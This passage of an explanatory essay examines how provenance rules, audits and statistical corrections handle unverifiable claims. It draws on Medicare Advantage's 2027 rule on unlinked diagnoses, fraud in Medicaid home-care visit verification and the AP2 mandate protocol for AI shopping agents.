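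A claim's history does matter when deciding who deserves credit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and it published a Lean version of the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covered the dispute that followed, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued directions that came from his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the proof, but that formalisation cannot settle where the ideas came from. Settling that would require records from inside the company.

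### Complete, cheap and public

The checks on the two mathematical results share three features. Passing one leaves no serious doubt about the claim. Each takes little effort relative to the claim's value. Each is also public, so a sceptic can repeat it without trusting the first checker. Checks on most claims that institutions handle lack at least one of these features.

| Claim | Does a check settle it? | Cost of a check | Who can do it |
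|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | Yes | Minutes | Anyone |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes, once people have vetted the formal statement | Minutes on a large server | Anyone with such a server |
| The tests pass on this code | Yes, for those tests | Usually small | Anyone with the code |
| This drug lowers blood pressure | Only to within a margin of error | Another trial | A funded research group |
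| A nurse visited this patient on Tuesday | Rarely | An interview or two | Whoever can reach the patient |

Claims do move up the table as they become easier to check. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians are already changing their habits, and Buckmaster held back one result because the proof checker Lean had not yet verified it, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). A rule requiring a source may make sense today but become pointless once somebody builds an easy, complete check.

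This kind of improvement seems unlikely for the nurse's visit on Tuesday, because the visit is over and even a better grader can only study the traces it left.

### What a source rule costs

The other main complaint about source rules is that they are an expensive way to reduce errors. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 claims a year at $100 each, and 400 of them are false. It introduces a source rule that stops 300 of the false claims, but under the rule the insurer also refuses 2% of the true ones because their paperwork went missing. Preparing the record costs each claimant $4.

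The rule saves the insurer $30,000 on false claims and $19,200 on true ones, a total of $49,200. Honest claimants lose that $19,200 and spend another $38,400 on paperwork, so stopping $30,000 of false payments costs them $57,600. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favor the rule. But the institution that writes the rule doesn't bear most of its costs, and it gains when it refuses a true claim. Its satisfaction with the rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is worth having.

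A statistical correction is much cheaper. The insurer investigates a random sample of claims, finds that 4% are false, and pays every claimant $96 instead of $100. Its total spending then equals the value of the true claims. With a sample of 400, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the truth. This margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of claims. US Medicare makes a broadly similar adjustment for how private insurers code diagnoses.

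The correction is right only on average. Each honest claimant loses $4, and each false claimant still collects $96. Like the percentages in the gatecrasher case, it gives nobody a reason to behave better. It also fails if claims become very easy to fabricate. If the insurer received 100,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones, it would have to cut payments by 99%, and honest claimants would get about a dollar each.

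Random audits with penalties deal with the incentive problem. Suppose the insurer audits a share $p$ of claims, and a false claim worth $g$ brings a fine $F$ if an auditor catches it. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

$$F > \frac{g\,(1-p)}{p}$$

If an insurer audits 2% of $100 claims at random, any fine above $4,900 is enough to make false claims unprofitable on average. The insurer spends $10,000 on 200 audits at $50 each, and most honest claimants are never audited.

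This assumes that auditors can find out the truth months later. If they catch only half of the false claims they examine, the fine has to exceed $9,900. Auditors will often ask for the visit notes, so claimants still need to keep records, but producing a record on request is probably easier than submitting one with every claim. Auditing also depends on the claimant being able to pay the fine. A company that files thousands of machine-written claims and then dissolves has little to fear from a fine, so the insurer is better off demanding evidence before it pays.

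### Mixed positions

Few people need to choose one rule for everything. One compromise follows Bentham and treats provenance as evidence to weigh alongside the rest. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false),

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(g \mid c)}{P(g \mid \neg c)} \times \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r \mid \neg c)}$$

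where $g$ is the grader's verdict and $r$ is now whether a proper record exists. Suppose half of all claims are true, and take the earlier grader that passes every true claim and 5% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 20. If 95% of true claims have a record and 20% of false ones do, then having a record multiplies the odds by 4.75, and lacking one divides them by 16. A claim that passes the grader is about 99% likely to be true with a record and about 56% likely without one. The insurer might pay the former at once and telephone the patient about the latter.

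If a complete check multiplied the odds by a million, dividing them by 16 would make no practical difference, which is why nobody asked for the history of the Riemann proof before accepting it. The formula assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of errors in the record, but a fraudster who can write a convincing bill may also be able to write a convincing record. And once claimants learn how much a record counts, more than 20% of false claims will come with one.

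The other compromise keeps the strict requirement but applies it only to claims that are hard to check and come from someone with a stake in the answer. The institution should check any claim that is easy to check. When a claim is hard to check but the claimant gains nothing either way, there is less reason to suspect invention, and the institution can weigh the evidence it has. Bentham might object that this repeats the old courts' mistake about interested witnesses, but those courts excluded such witnesses altogether. This rule only requires them to bring a record, and it allows exceptions for people who could not have made one.

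This seems the more practical compromise for institutions that handle claims in bulk, because clerks and programs can apply it without estimating any probabilities. How much it achieves depends on facts about particular fields. Five questions divide the two positions:

1. Does a source rule remove false claims or reroute them? Claimants may simply attach the same claims to whichever events qualify.
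2. Who makes the record? If the claimant writes it, the record may be little more than a second claim.
3. Does authentic mean reliable? A court can be certain that an expert wrote a report and still have to ask whether the expert's method works.
4. Do traceable data improve findings? Scientists could instead put the effort into repeating the study.
5. Which approach is harder to game, once people know that their money or their score depends on it?

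## Whether tying diagnoses to visits removes false claims or reroutes them

From 2027, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, will stop paying private insurers for certain diagnoses that they haven't tied to a patient's visit. This will test on a large scale whether requiring a source removes claims or reroutes them. Some of the unlinked diagnoses will disappear, but the best available forecast is that insurers will find a visit for most of them.

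### Why a diagnosis is worth money

About half of Medicare's members, 32 million people in 2023, have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. The insurer gets a fixed amount per member, adjusted for how ill the member is:

$$\text{payment} = \text{base rate} \times \text{risk score}$$

A member's risk score is the sum of one number for age, sex and circumstances and another for each group of serious conditions on record. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that a score of 1.0 means the member's expected spending equals the average in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. If, for illustration, the base rate is $13,000 and heart failure adds 0.3 to the score, a heart failure diagnosis brings the insurer an extra $3,900 a year.

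Without some adjustment of this kind, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But the adjustment also pays insurers more when more illness is recorded. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to write down a condition that isn't the main reason for the visit, because their pay mostly depends on the procedure. Medicare Advantage insurers have a strong reason to get those conditions recorded. MedPAC estimates that the extra diagnoses will add about $22 billion to their payments in 2026, even after a standard deduction meant to offset them.

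The extra diagnoses can be correct and still lead to overpayment. Medicare sets the payment for each condition based on the costs of traditional Medicare patients whose doctors recorded it. Suppose those patients cost $4,000 a year more than others. If an insurer searches harder and finds mild cases that cost only $500 more, it still collects $4,000 for each. A rule that removed all the false diagnoses would therefore leave some of the overpayment in place.

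Insurers can find more diagnoses through a chart review, in which they or a contractor search a member's medical notes for conditions the doctor didn't report. The contractor may employ people with medical coding experience or use AI software, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the US health department. Chart reviews can also remove diagnoses a doctor reported by mistake.

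### Linked and unlinked records

Insurers send the results to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS's *2027 Advance Notice*, which proposed the new rule, describes the records they use. An encounter record reports the items and services a member received, and insurers must send one even if nobody billed for the service. A chart review record adds diagnoses to a member's file or deletes them. A linked chart review record identifies the earlier encounter record that the diagnoses belong to. An unlinked one doesn't, and the insurer doesn't have to say what service the member received.

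Medicare has long required that a diagnosis come from a face-to-face visit, which can include a video call but not a telephone call. For encounter records, a CMS program checks the dates and the codes for the type of service. It can't check these for unlinked records, so CMS relied on insurers to send only qualifying diagnoses and to attest that their data were accurate. MedPAC estimates that 42% of chart reviews in the 2023 data were unlinked.

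The new rule appears in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), published on 6 April. Insurers can still send unlinked chart reviews, but the diagnoses in them will no longer raise a risk score. CMS reported that insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023 and that it couldn't match about 85% of them to any encounter.

There are two exceptions. If a member moves from one Medicare Advantage company to another, the new insurer's unlinked records still count, because it may not have the old insurer's encounter records. This does not apply to people arriving from traditional Medicare. The other exception is for PACE, the Program of All-inclusive Care for the Elderly, whose centres provide some services without producing a claim. In 2024, CMS told the centres that they could report the diagnoses on unlinked records.

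CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will reduce payments by 1.53%. Without the exception for people who switch insurers, the reduction would have been 1.78%, so the exception reduces the projected saving by about a seventh. JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies* valued a 1.53% cut at $7.12 billion when CMS proposed it. Insurers will still receive more money overall in 2027 because other changes outweigh the cut.

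Most commenters on the proposal opposed a ban without exceptions. They argued that some correct diagnoses can't be linked for technical reasons, that smaller insurers would suffer most, and that a chronic illness doesn't always produce a claim every year. CMS replied that an encounter record isn't a claim for payment, and that an insurer can and must report any service a member received. That answers the complaint about missing claims fairly well, but it doesn't help an insurer whose clinics send it poor data.

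### One diagnosis under the new rule

Suppose Ruth, who is 76, sees her doctor about a sore knee on 12 March 2026. The doctor writes in the notes that her heart failure is stable, but the encounter record mentions only the knee. In 2027 a contractor runs software over the notes and finds the mention of heart failure.

The old rule let the insurer put the diagnosis on an unlinked record and collect the $3,900. Under the new rule, that record adds nothing to Ruth's score, but the insurer can send the diagnosis again with the reference number of the March encounter, since insurers have until at least 31 January 2028 to send data for 2027 payments. Medicare will then pay, as it should, because a doctor did record the condition at a visit.

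Now suppose the doctor wrote "no sign of heart failure" and the software misread it as a diagnosis of heart failure. The insurer can link that diagnosis to the March visit just as easily. The CMS program checks whether the visit was of an acceptable kind without examining the notes, so somebody has to read them to find the mistake.

The rule makes a difference if the only mention of heart failure is in a hospital letter from 2023. Payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses from visits in 2026, so an honest insurer has no visit that supports the heart failure diagnosis. It can, however, send a nurse to Ruth's home. If Ruth tells the nurse that a doctor once said she had heart failure, and the nurse records it as a current diagnosis, the insurer now has a visit with heart failure in its notes. A visit before the end of 2026 counts toward the insurer's 2027 payment, and one in 2027 counts toward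 2028.

### Fiedler's argument

In a February letter to CMS, which Brookings (2026) published, the economist Matthew Fiedler argued that insurers could often link the same records to an encounter, and could otherwise encourage a doctor or nurse to record the diagnosis at a later visit. He therefore predicted that the rule would save much less than CMS expected.

His main evidence was that fewer than 0.1% of members had an unlinked chart review and no encounter record during the year. If nearly everyone with an unlinked chart review has seen a doctor, there is probably a visit to link it to. He also noted that some insurers already link nearly all their chart reviews, which suggests that an insurer can usually do this if it sets up its systems for it.

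This figure measures something different from CMS's finding that 85% of unlinked records matched no encounter, though the two seem to conflict. A third count, by MedPAC, helps explain the gap.

| Who counted | What they counted | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, in the data Fiedler used (2022) | Members | Any encounter record that year | 13,181 members, or 0.05%, had a chart review and no encounter |
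| MedPAC (2023) | Unlinked records | Same member and same dates | 80% matched |
| CMS, in the April announcement (2023) | Unlinked records | Details such as the member, the billing provider and a date within three days | About 15% matched |

If an unlinked record lists a June visit by Ruth to a heart clinic, but the insurer never reported a visit there, the record is one of the 85%. Ruth has an encounter from March, so she isn't one of the 13,181.

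If the analyses behind the 80% and 15% figures covered roughly the same records, at least 65% of unlinked records have an encounter for the right person on the right date, but not under the right billing provider. The explanation may be innocent. For example, a doctor may bill through a group, and the contractor may have entered the doctor's own number. The insurer can then correct the number and link the record properly. But the diagnosis may also have come from a different service that the insurer never reported, in which case linking it to the same-day visit would tie it to a real event that wasn't its source. The published figures don't show how common each case is.

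CMS doesn't really dispute that insurers can link these records. It said that most of them either should have been encounter records in the first place or could be linked to one that exists. MedPAC, which supported the rule, also expected insurers to link most of them and the saving to be much lower than the estimate. If insurers recapture a share $q$ of the money at stake, then

$$\text{saving} = 1.53\% \times (1 - q)$$

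With $q$ at 80%, the saving is about 0.3% of payments, or $1.4 billion. This is a rough estimate, since 80% of the records may not account for 80% of the money.

Fiedler thought the rule could even do more harm than good. Insurers would spend money linking records and arranging visits, and would pass some of the cost to the government and their members. If they recaptured nearly all the diagnoses, Medicare would pay for the extra administration and get very little back.

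CMS answered that it wanted to know which service each diagnosis came from, and wasn't aiming for any particular reduction in payments. That information is useful even if insurers supply a link for every record, because it tells an auditor which visit the insurer is relying on. An insurer may also be more reluctant to attribute a diagnosis to a particular visit when the notes from that visit contradict it, though how reluctant probably depends on how often anyone checks.

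It is too early to measure how much relinking insurers will do, because they can submit data for the rule's first year until at least the end of January 2028. Companies that sell chart reviews began adapting before the rule was final. Advantmed told insurers that reviews would have to move from standalone searches of old notes to "fully integrated, encounter-supported workflows". This sales pitch doesn't show what insurers have done, but it matches the response Fiedler predicted. The best evidence will be whether linked records increase as unlinked ones fall, and whether the linked visits were with the provider who made the diagnosis.

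### Home visits that already pass

The other route, a new visit, has a long history. Many insurers send a nurse or other clinician to members' homes to review their health, risks and daily life, which is called a health risk assessment. These assessments produce ordinary encounter records, so their diagnoses already satisfy the 2027 rule.

The inspector general looked for diagnoses that appeared in an insurer's 2022 records only on an assessment or on a chart review linked to one. These diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023. That is slightly more than CMS hoped to save by excluding unlinked records, and nearly all of it came from records that Medicare will still accept. The diagnoses belonged to 1.7 million people and included serious conditions such as diabetes and congestive heart failure. Most people with such conditions would presumably have had a test, a prescription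 review or another appointment for them within the year.

Each home assessment led to an average of $1,869 in extra payments to the insurer, compared with $365 for an assessment in a clinic or other facility. Home assessments made up 13% of the records in the study but accounted for 46% of these payments. Some diagnoses came mostly from home visits. Of the 80,130 people whose assessment or linked chart review led to payment for secondary hyperaldosteronism, a hormone disorder, 74% got the diagnosis at home and 3% in a facility.

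The $7.5 billion is what Medicare paid for diagnoses that rested on a single kind of event. It is not a measure of false diagnoses. The inspector general's staff didn't read any medical notes or check whether insurers had failed to report later visits. Insurers didn't have to label their assessments, so the staff identified them from billing codes and may have included some ordinary appointments.

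UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, received $3.7 billion of the total, according to Healthcare Dive. In a statement defending its HouseCalls home visits, UnitedHealth Group (2024) said that most diagnoses from the visits don't increase its payments, and that 75% of patients receive primary care in a clinic within 90 days. The 75% figure would be more persuasive if it counted only care for the conditions found during the visit, since it could include a patient who saw a doctor two months later about a cough.

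In July 2026 UnitedHealth published a review of the program by FTI Consulting, an outside firm it had hired. FTI took a random sample of 200 visits from 2025, which had produced 494 paid condition groups. UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context* reports that the medical record supported 96.6% of these groups. FTI later confirmed 12 of the other 17 using further records and paid claims, which brought the figure to 99%.

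"Supported" here means that the diagnosis the insurer submitted also appears in the notes. FTI compared the codes with the notes from the same home visit, as Kelly explains in *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*. It did not check whether the diagnoses were medically correct, and a company spokesperson told Kelly that this was consistent with how CMS runs its own audits. If a nurse wrongly writes that Ruth has heart failure and the company submits heart failure, the diagnosis counts as supported.

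FTI's finding that UnitedHealth usually submits what its clinicians write down is therefore compatible with the inspector general's finding that many diagnoses of this kind appear nowhere else. The health economist Paul Jacobs told Kelly that even if the company codes accurately, "accuracy isn't the point", because Medicare is paying billions for diagnoses that often lead to no care.

### Are the visits staged?

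A staged event is a real event that somebody arranged mainly so that claims could be tied to it. A reasonable test is whether the insurer would still have sent the nurse if it earned nothing from the diagnoses.

Insurers still have good reasons to send a nurse. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that runs HouseCalls, says the visits include a full physical examination. They may also include tests for diabetes and colorectal cancer. CMS encourages insurers to assess members every year. Some people rarely get to a clinic, and a nurse visiting them at home can notice things that a doctor in an office would miss.

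But a nurse's visit that brings in $1,869 on average is probably worthwhile for an insurer even if it does nothing for the patient, and insurers have a clear reason to send nurses to the members most likely to yield new diagnoses. The most suspicious cases are 14,103 people for whom insurers reported one home assessment in 2022 and no other service. Insurers received an estimated $60.6 million for their diagnoses. Some of these people may have had care that insurers failed to report or that Medicare Advantage didn't cover, such as treatment through the Veterans Health Administration, but it is hard to see how the diagnoses helped most of them.

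This evidence doesn't justify calling the whole program staged, because the same visit can help the patient and profit the insurer. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose came first. A source rule can't settle this, because it checks only whether a visit of the right kind took place. The insurer can decide how many such visits there are, and each can support several diagnoses, so requiring a visit does little to limit the number of paid claims.

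False diagnoses can also come from ordinary clinics. *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that The Villages Health, a group of clinics in Florida, settled in August 2026 over allegations that it had made up diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage patients between 2020 and 2024. Requiring a link to a visit does little to stop a clinic that holds the visit and also invents the diagnosis.

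### Deductions and audits

The main alternative to checking where diagnoses come from is to assume that insurers record too many and pay less for all of them. CMS cuts every Medicare Advantage risk score by 5.9%, the minimum the law allows, and will do so again in 2027. With this approach, CMS assesses the claims as a group by comparing them with what doctors record in traditional Medicare.

MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage scores in 2026 are about 10% too high before the deduction and that payments are about 4% too high after it. Fiedler calculated that CMS would need to raise the deduction by about 1.6 percentage points to close the gap in 2027 if its forecasts were right, and by about 3 points if insurers recaptured everything from their unlinked records. A larger deduction needs no new paperwork, and an insurer can't avoid it by finding a visit to link to a diagnosis. CMS still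 concluded that a 5.9% deduction was enough.

A uniform deduction ignores how much insurers differ in inflating their scores. Suppose one insurer's scores are 20% too high and another's are correct. After a 5.9% cut, Medicare still overpays the first by about 13% and underpays the second by about 6%. Like the $96 payments in the earlier insurance example, the deduction corrects the average but rewards whoever exaggerates most. Fiedler agrees that a deduction tailored to each insurer would be better, but says it is difficult to design and that setting the uniform deduction too low only makes payments less accurate on average.

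CMS has had more success by changing which diagnoses raise payments. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a new version of the risk score that dropped or limited conditions where insurers seemed to have too much discretion. MedPAC estimates that scores in 2024 were inflated by 8.8 percentage points less under the new version than under the old one. That reduction is several times what CMS expects from the unlinked-record rule. The cuts were also largest for the insurers that had recorded the most diagnoses. But an insurer now gets nothing extra for a member who really has one of the dropped conditions and needs expensive care for it.

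Audits are the only one of these methods that involves reading the notes. The auditor checks whether the medical records of a sample of members contain the diagnoses that Medicare paid for. In September 2026 the inspector general published audits of two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, that found almost $180 million in overpayments for 2020 and 2021, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026). *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million* (Cathell, 2026) reports that at least $46.9 million of this went to UnitedHealthcare.

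These results don't contradict the 97% in FTI's review. FTI sampled home visits at random, while the inspector general's audits select diagnoses that are especially likely to be wrong. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025) explains this about an earlier audit in the series. The review and the audits also covered different years. Neither failure rate can be assumed to hold for all Medicare Advantage diagnoses.

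How well audits deter insurers depends on whether Medicare can legally extrapolate, which means assuming that a plan's other members are like the audited sample. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of a plan's 100,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $300. The plan repays $60,000 if Medicare can recover only what the auditor found, and $30 million if it can extrapolate. In the first case, exaggerating is profitable. In the second, the insurer can expect to lose roughly what it gained, but it pays no additional penalty. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* reported in December 2025 that CMS's authority to extrapolate depended on continuing litigation.

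Audits are also slow. The two from September concern payments made five or six years ago. A source rule applies before the final payment and can make a later audit easier by identifying the visit to check, so using both would work better than using either alone. But neither would catch many of the diagnoses behind the $7.5 billion if the visits took place and the nurses' notes match the codes.

The inspector general has proposed a stricter source rule for these cases. Medicare could refuse to pay for diagnoses found only in home assessments, or pay only if the member's medical record showed that the insurer had taken real steps to connect them with care. CMS rejected the recommendation, saying that the inspector general hadn't checked the diagnoses against medical records and that there was no definitive way to tell which visits were home assessments. The inspector general replied that CMS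 could require insurers to label them. The web page for HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* still lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due in July 2027.

Insurers could try to get around this rule too, by booking follow-up appointments that achieve little. But a second appointment would cost them more than a second line in the nurse's notes. The doctor might also find that Ruth doesn't have heart failure, and if she does, she will at least have seen a doctor about it.

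## Who makes the record in home-care visits and purchases by AI agents

Medicare's new rule on diagnoses mostly assumes that the visits happened. In home care under Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes or disabilities, whether a visit happened is often in dispute. An aide helps someone wash and eat in a private house, and usually only the two of them know whether the aide came. States are supposed to pay only if there is an electronic record of the visit. But the aide or the aide's agency makes that record, and both have a financial incentive to report a visit.

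In Google's protocol for purchases by AI shopping agents, the buyer, who will have to pay, signs the record, not the merchant, who wants the money. This is an advantage over home-care records. But a buyer's signature shows only that the buyer agreed to pay for a service, while a home-care record is meant to show that somebody delivered one.

### Matching a claim to a visit

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to use electronic visit verification (EVV), a phone- or computer-based system for recording home visits. It has applied to personal care, such as help with eating, dressing and bathing, since 2020, and to home health care since 2023. The system must capture six things electronically:

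1. the type of service
2. who received it
3. the date
4. the place
5. who provided it
6. when it began and ended

HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026) describes how home-care visits are recorded and checked against claims. When an aide arrives, they open an app, select the client and the service, and start the visit. The app records the time and the phone's GPS position, and does so again when the aide checks out. An aide without the app can telephone the system, which recognises the number. The agency then reviews the record, fills in anything missing, and bills the state separately. The state's computer denies the claim if it finds no verified visit with the same agency, client, type of service and date.

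Those four comparisons leave out the place, the individual aide and the hours. This may help explain how Colorado paid one claim for 3,876 quarter-hour units over eight days, or about 121 hours of care a day, when the timesheets supported about five. The agency said it had billed months of old visits under March 2024 dates after delays in renewing clients' eligibility held up its billing. If so, much of the care may have been real, but the claim was tied to the wrong days and the match didn't detect the error.

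### What the auditors found in Colorado

The inspector general's staff randomly sampled 160 of the 1.3 million claims that Colorado paid for personal care under its largest program of this kind in the year to June 2024. Each "claim" here is a claim line, which can cover one visit or many. The staff found at least one problem with the visit records for 91 of the 160 claims.

| Problem | Claims affected, out of 160 |
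|---|---|
| The agency typed in one or more visits by hand | 62 |
| One or more visits had no record at all | 17 |
| The record gave no location | 16 |
| GPS placed the aide somewhere unexpected, or gave no position, and nobody resolved it | 16 |

Some claims had more than one problem, so the rows add up to more than 91. Allowing for how they drew the sample, the auditors estimated that 52% of all the claims had such problems, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

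These are failures of record-keeping, and the auditors did not find that half the visits were invented. Some of the records are still hard to trust. For one client, the agency entered all 185 visits in a year by hand. One claim covered 58 visits, each with the explanation that staff had forgotten to clock in or out. Another covered 29 dates, only six of which had a record. Colorado paid it because its system doesn't check every date when a claim covers several.

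For 55 of the 160 claims, the underlying record gave no location, but Colorado's database showed the client's home address as the place of the visit because the state's software had filled it in by default.

A record can also look correct but name the wrong person. On five consecutive days, the app recorded one aide at a client's home, with matching GPS coordinates, while a different aide signed the timesheets. The agency explained that the first aide had car trouble and the second had filled in. The client probably got the care, but somebody must have checked in under the absent aide's name, and the GPS data would not have revealed it.

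Colorado objected most strongly to the criticism of manual entries. It pointed out that the law requires six pieces of information but doesn't say how an agency must enter them. It also noted that only 19% to 25% of visits statewide are manual, compared with 38% of claims in the sample. These figures are closer than they look, because the auditors counted a claim if even one of its visits was manual. If 20% of visits are manual and each claim covers two visits, about 36% of claims will include at least one manual visit.

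The HHS OIG auditors agreed that manual entries are legal and asked Colorado to limit them. The $8 million federal refund they sought was for other faults, such as excessive hours and missing background checks on aides. An agency that reads the report could reasonably conclude that entering visits by hand is still fairly safe.

*Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument* (Wachira and Kiriama, 2026) cites a 2024 audit by the New York State Comptroller that found $14.5 billion in Medicaid payments for personal care without the required verification. That isn't an estimate of fraud, and most of the care may well have taken place. But a rule that allows $14.5 billion in payments without a record doesn't yet work as a provenance requirement.

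### Clocking in from elsewhere

On 4 August 2026, federal and state prosecutors in Philadelphia announced charges against 19 defendants over more than $4 million in claims, according to the IRS's *The Fraud Division announces charges against 19 defendants* (2026). The prosecutors allege that aides billed for home care while in prison, in hospital, driving for a ride-share company or on holiday abroad. One aide allegedly claimed more than 24 hours of work in a day over 1,100 times, and claimed to have cared for up to seven people at once. These are allegations, but in an older Pennsylvania case a man pleaded guilty to claiming for home care while he was in Saudi Arabia and other places. Nineteen other defendants in that case had already pleaded guilty.

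Electronic verification was supposed to stop false claims of home-care visits. David Metcalf, the chief federal prosecutor in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer why it hadn't (*How to get paid for providing home care services in Philadelphia*, 2026). An aide can switch off the phone's location services, leaving the system no position to record. If the aide telephones instead, the system records where the phone is registered, not where it is. The aide or the client can also simply tap a button, but Metcalf said "that record doesn't actually establish that the person was actually there".

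The client's part matters because the client is the one witness who could contradict the aide. In one of the federal cases described in IRS's *Dozens charged with health care fraud in federal and state cases* (2026), two clients allegedly clocked in for aides who weren't there, costing Medicaid about $445,000. In another, an aide allegedly paid clients to go along with the scheme. Managers can also falsify the record. In a separate case from nearby Bucks County, the Justice Department alleges that a home-care company's owners and managers made the verification calls themselves.

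Nobody needs to break into the software for any of this. The record has perfect integrity, but it was false from the start.

The records were still of some use, because a false clock-in places the aide at a particular house at a particular time, and an investigator can compare that with prison logs, ride-share trips or holiday photographs. A program that added up each aide's hours would also have detected a 30-hour day. Medicaid could have run that check before paying, even without better proof that an aide was in the house.

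### One agency in Massachusetts

In a preprint, Wachira and Kiriama analysed a single agency's records of 15,172 visits by 52 caregivers to 120 patients in Massachusetts between January and May 2026. GPS exceptions, meaning warnings about the location, appeared on 83.6% of the visits.

A warning is weak evidence that a visit was false. Among the 4,983 visits with distance data, the median check-in was 391 metres from the patient's address. A poor signal, a badly mapped address or an aide checking in from the bus stop could explain many of these gaps. The 516 check-ins more than 50 kilometres away are harder to explain. One employee recorded 90.5% of 1,441 visits, across four types of service, as lasting exactly eight minutes. Some pairs of consecutive visits would have required the caregiver to drive between towns at up to 230 miles an hour.

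Those speeds prove that at least one time or place in each pair is wrong. Wachira and Kiriama go further and call the speeds mathematical proof that someone fabricated the locations. But they also found weeks in which nobody made any entries from Monday to Thursday and someone entered the visits in bulk on Friday. Careless bulk entry could produce impossible journeys without anyone inventing a visit.

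Data from one agency can show that records this bad exist and reach a state's system, but not how common they are. This agency agreed to share its data while the 20 others contacted by telephone did not, and it is hard to say which way that biases the result. Massachusetts also hadn't yet started refusing claims that lacked a proper record, so staff had less reason to be careful than they will once it does.

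The finding about software probably applies more widely. Agencies often keep their records in commercial programs, which send them to the state. Customer support at one supplier, WellSky, told the researchers that an agency can change a flagged visit to a verified one before sending it. Another, Axxess, said that most agencies use its "Exception Center" and that an agency can reach 100% compliance this way. In an example on the Axxess help pages, the user selects a reason, types a clinician's signature and clicks a button to update the visit. A second agency in the study used this procedure and reported 96% compliance. A state official can't tell from that figure how many visits the GPS confirmed and how many the office confirmed.

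### Why the exception route decides what the rule is worth

Every state needs some exception route because phones break, rural houses have no signal, and aides forget to check out after a long shift. If Medicaid refused to pay for these visits, aides would lose wages they had earned, and some would stop taking clients in places with bad reception. Colorado warned that strict limits on manual entries could disrupt care for this reason.

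The trouble is that cheats choose their route. Suppose the app lets through 10% of false visits and manual entry lets through 90%. If 20% of all visits are manual, it is tempting to average the two and conclude that about 26% of false visits get paid. But someone inventing a visit will use whichever route works better, so the chance of payment is

$$\max(0.10,\ 0.90) = 0.90$$

and it would be the same if only 1% of honest visits were manual. Improving the app from 10% to 1% would achieve nothing for Medicaid until somebody tightened the manual route.

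A cap helps by limiting use of the weak route. If each aide may use three manual entries a month, an aide who invents 20 visits can expect payment for about 4.4 of them ($3 \times 0.9 + 17 \times 0.1$) instead of 18. But honest aides with unreliable phones would also run out of entries, so it seems better for the fourth entry to trigger a check than an automatic refusal. Wachira and Kiriama propose something similar, along with random audits of manual visits and separate reporting of visits verified by GPS and visits verified by hand by staff. Separate reporting would take little effort and would make a figure like 96% much more informative.

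They also want devices fixed inside patients' homes and supervised biometric enrolment. These measures would stop an aide from clocking in from the street. They would be less useful against a patient who lets the aide in for two minutes, and they would impose a lot of surveillance on people who are ill and mostly honest.

### Purchases that the buyer signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts with the party who has the most to lose from a false record. Google introduced it in 2025 so that an AI agent could shop and pay on someone's behalf, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what the buyer has authorised. Suppose Ana wants running shoes in size 40 for at most $120, and is at her computer while the agent shops. The purchase goes like this:

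1. The agent finds a pair for $110 and fills a cart at the shop.
2. The shop signs a description of the final cart, called the checkout. Its hash digest begins 7c1e.
3. The agent asks Ana's credential provider, a company that holds her payment details, which cards she has, and picks one.
4. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase of this cart, and a payment mandate, which authorises the payment for it. Both contain the digest 7c1e.
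5. A "trusted surface", a screen that has to run on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows Ana what she is agreeing to. She approves, and both mandates get a signature.
6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the cart it signed. Its payment processor checks the token and takes the $110.
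8. The shop issues a checkout receipt and the processor a payment receipt. Each receipt refers to the digest of the mandate it answers.

If any check on the mandates fails, the company doing the check must refuse and return a receipt that gives the error. Mandates have no equivalent of the reason code that turns a flagged home visit into a verified one.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the buyer's signature in step 5 can be made with either Ana's own key or one belonging to a trusted provider of agents. If the provider's key is used, the shop is relying on that company's word that Ana saw the screen and approved it.

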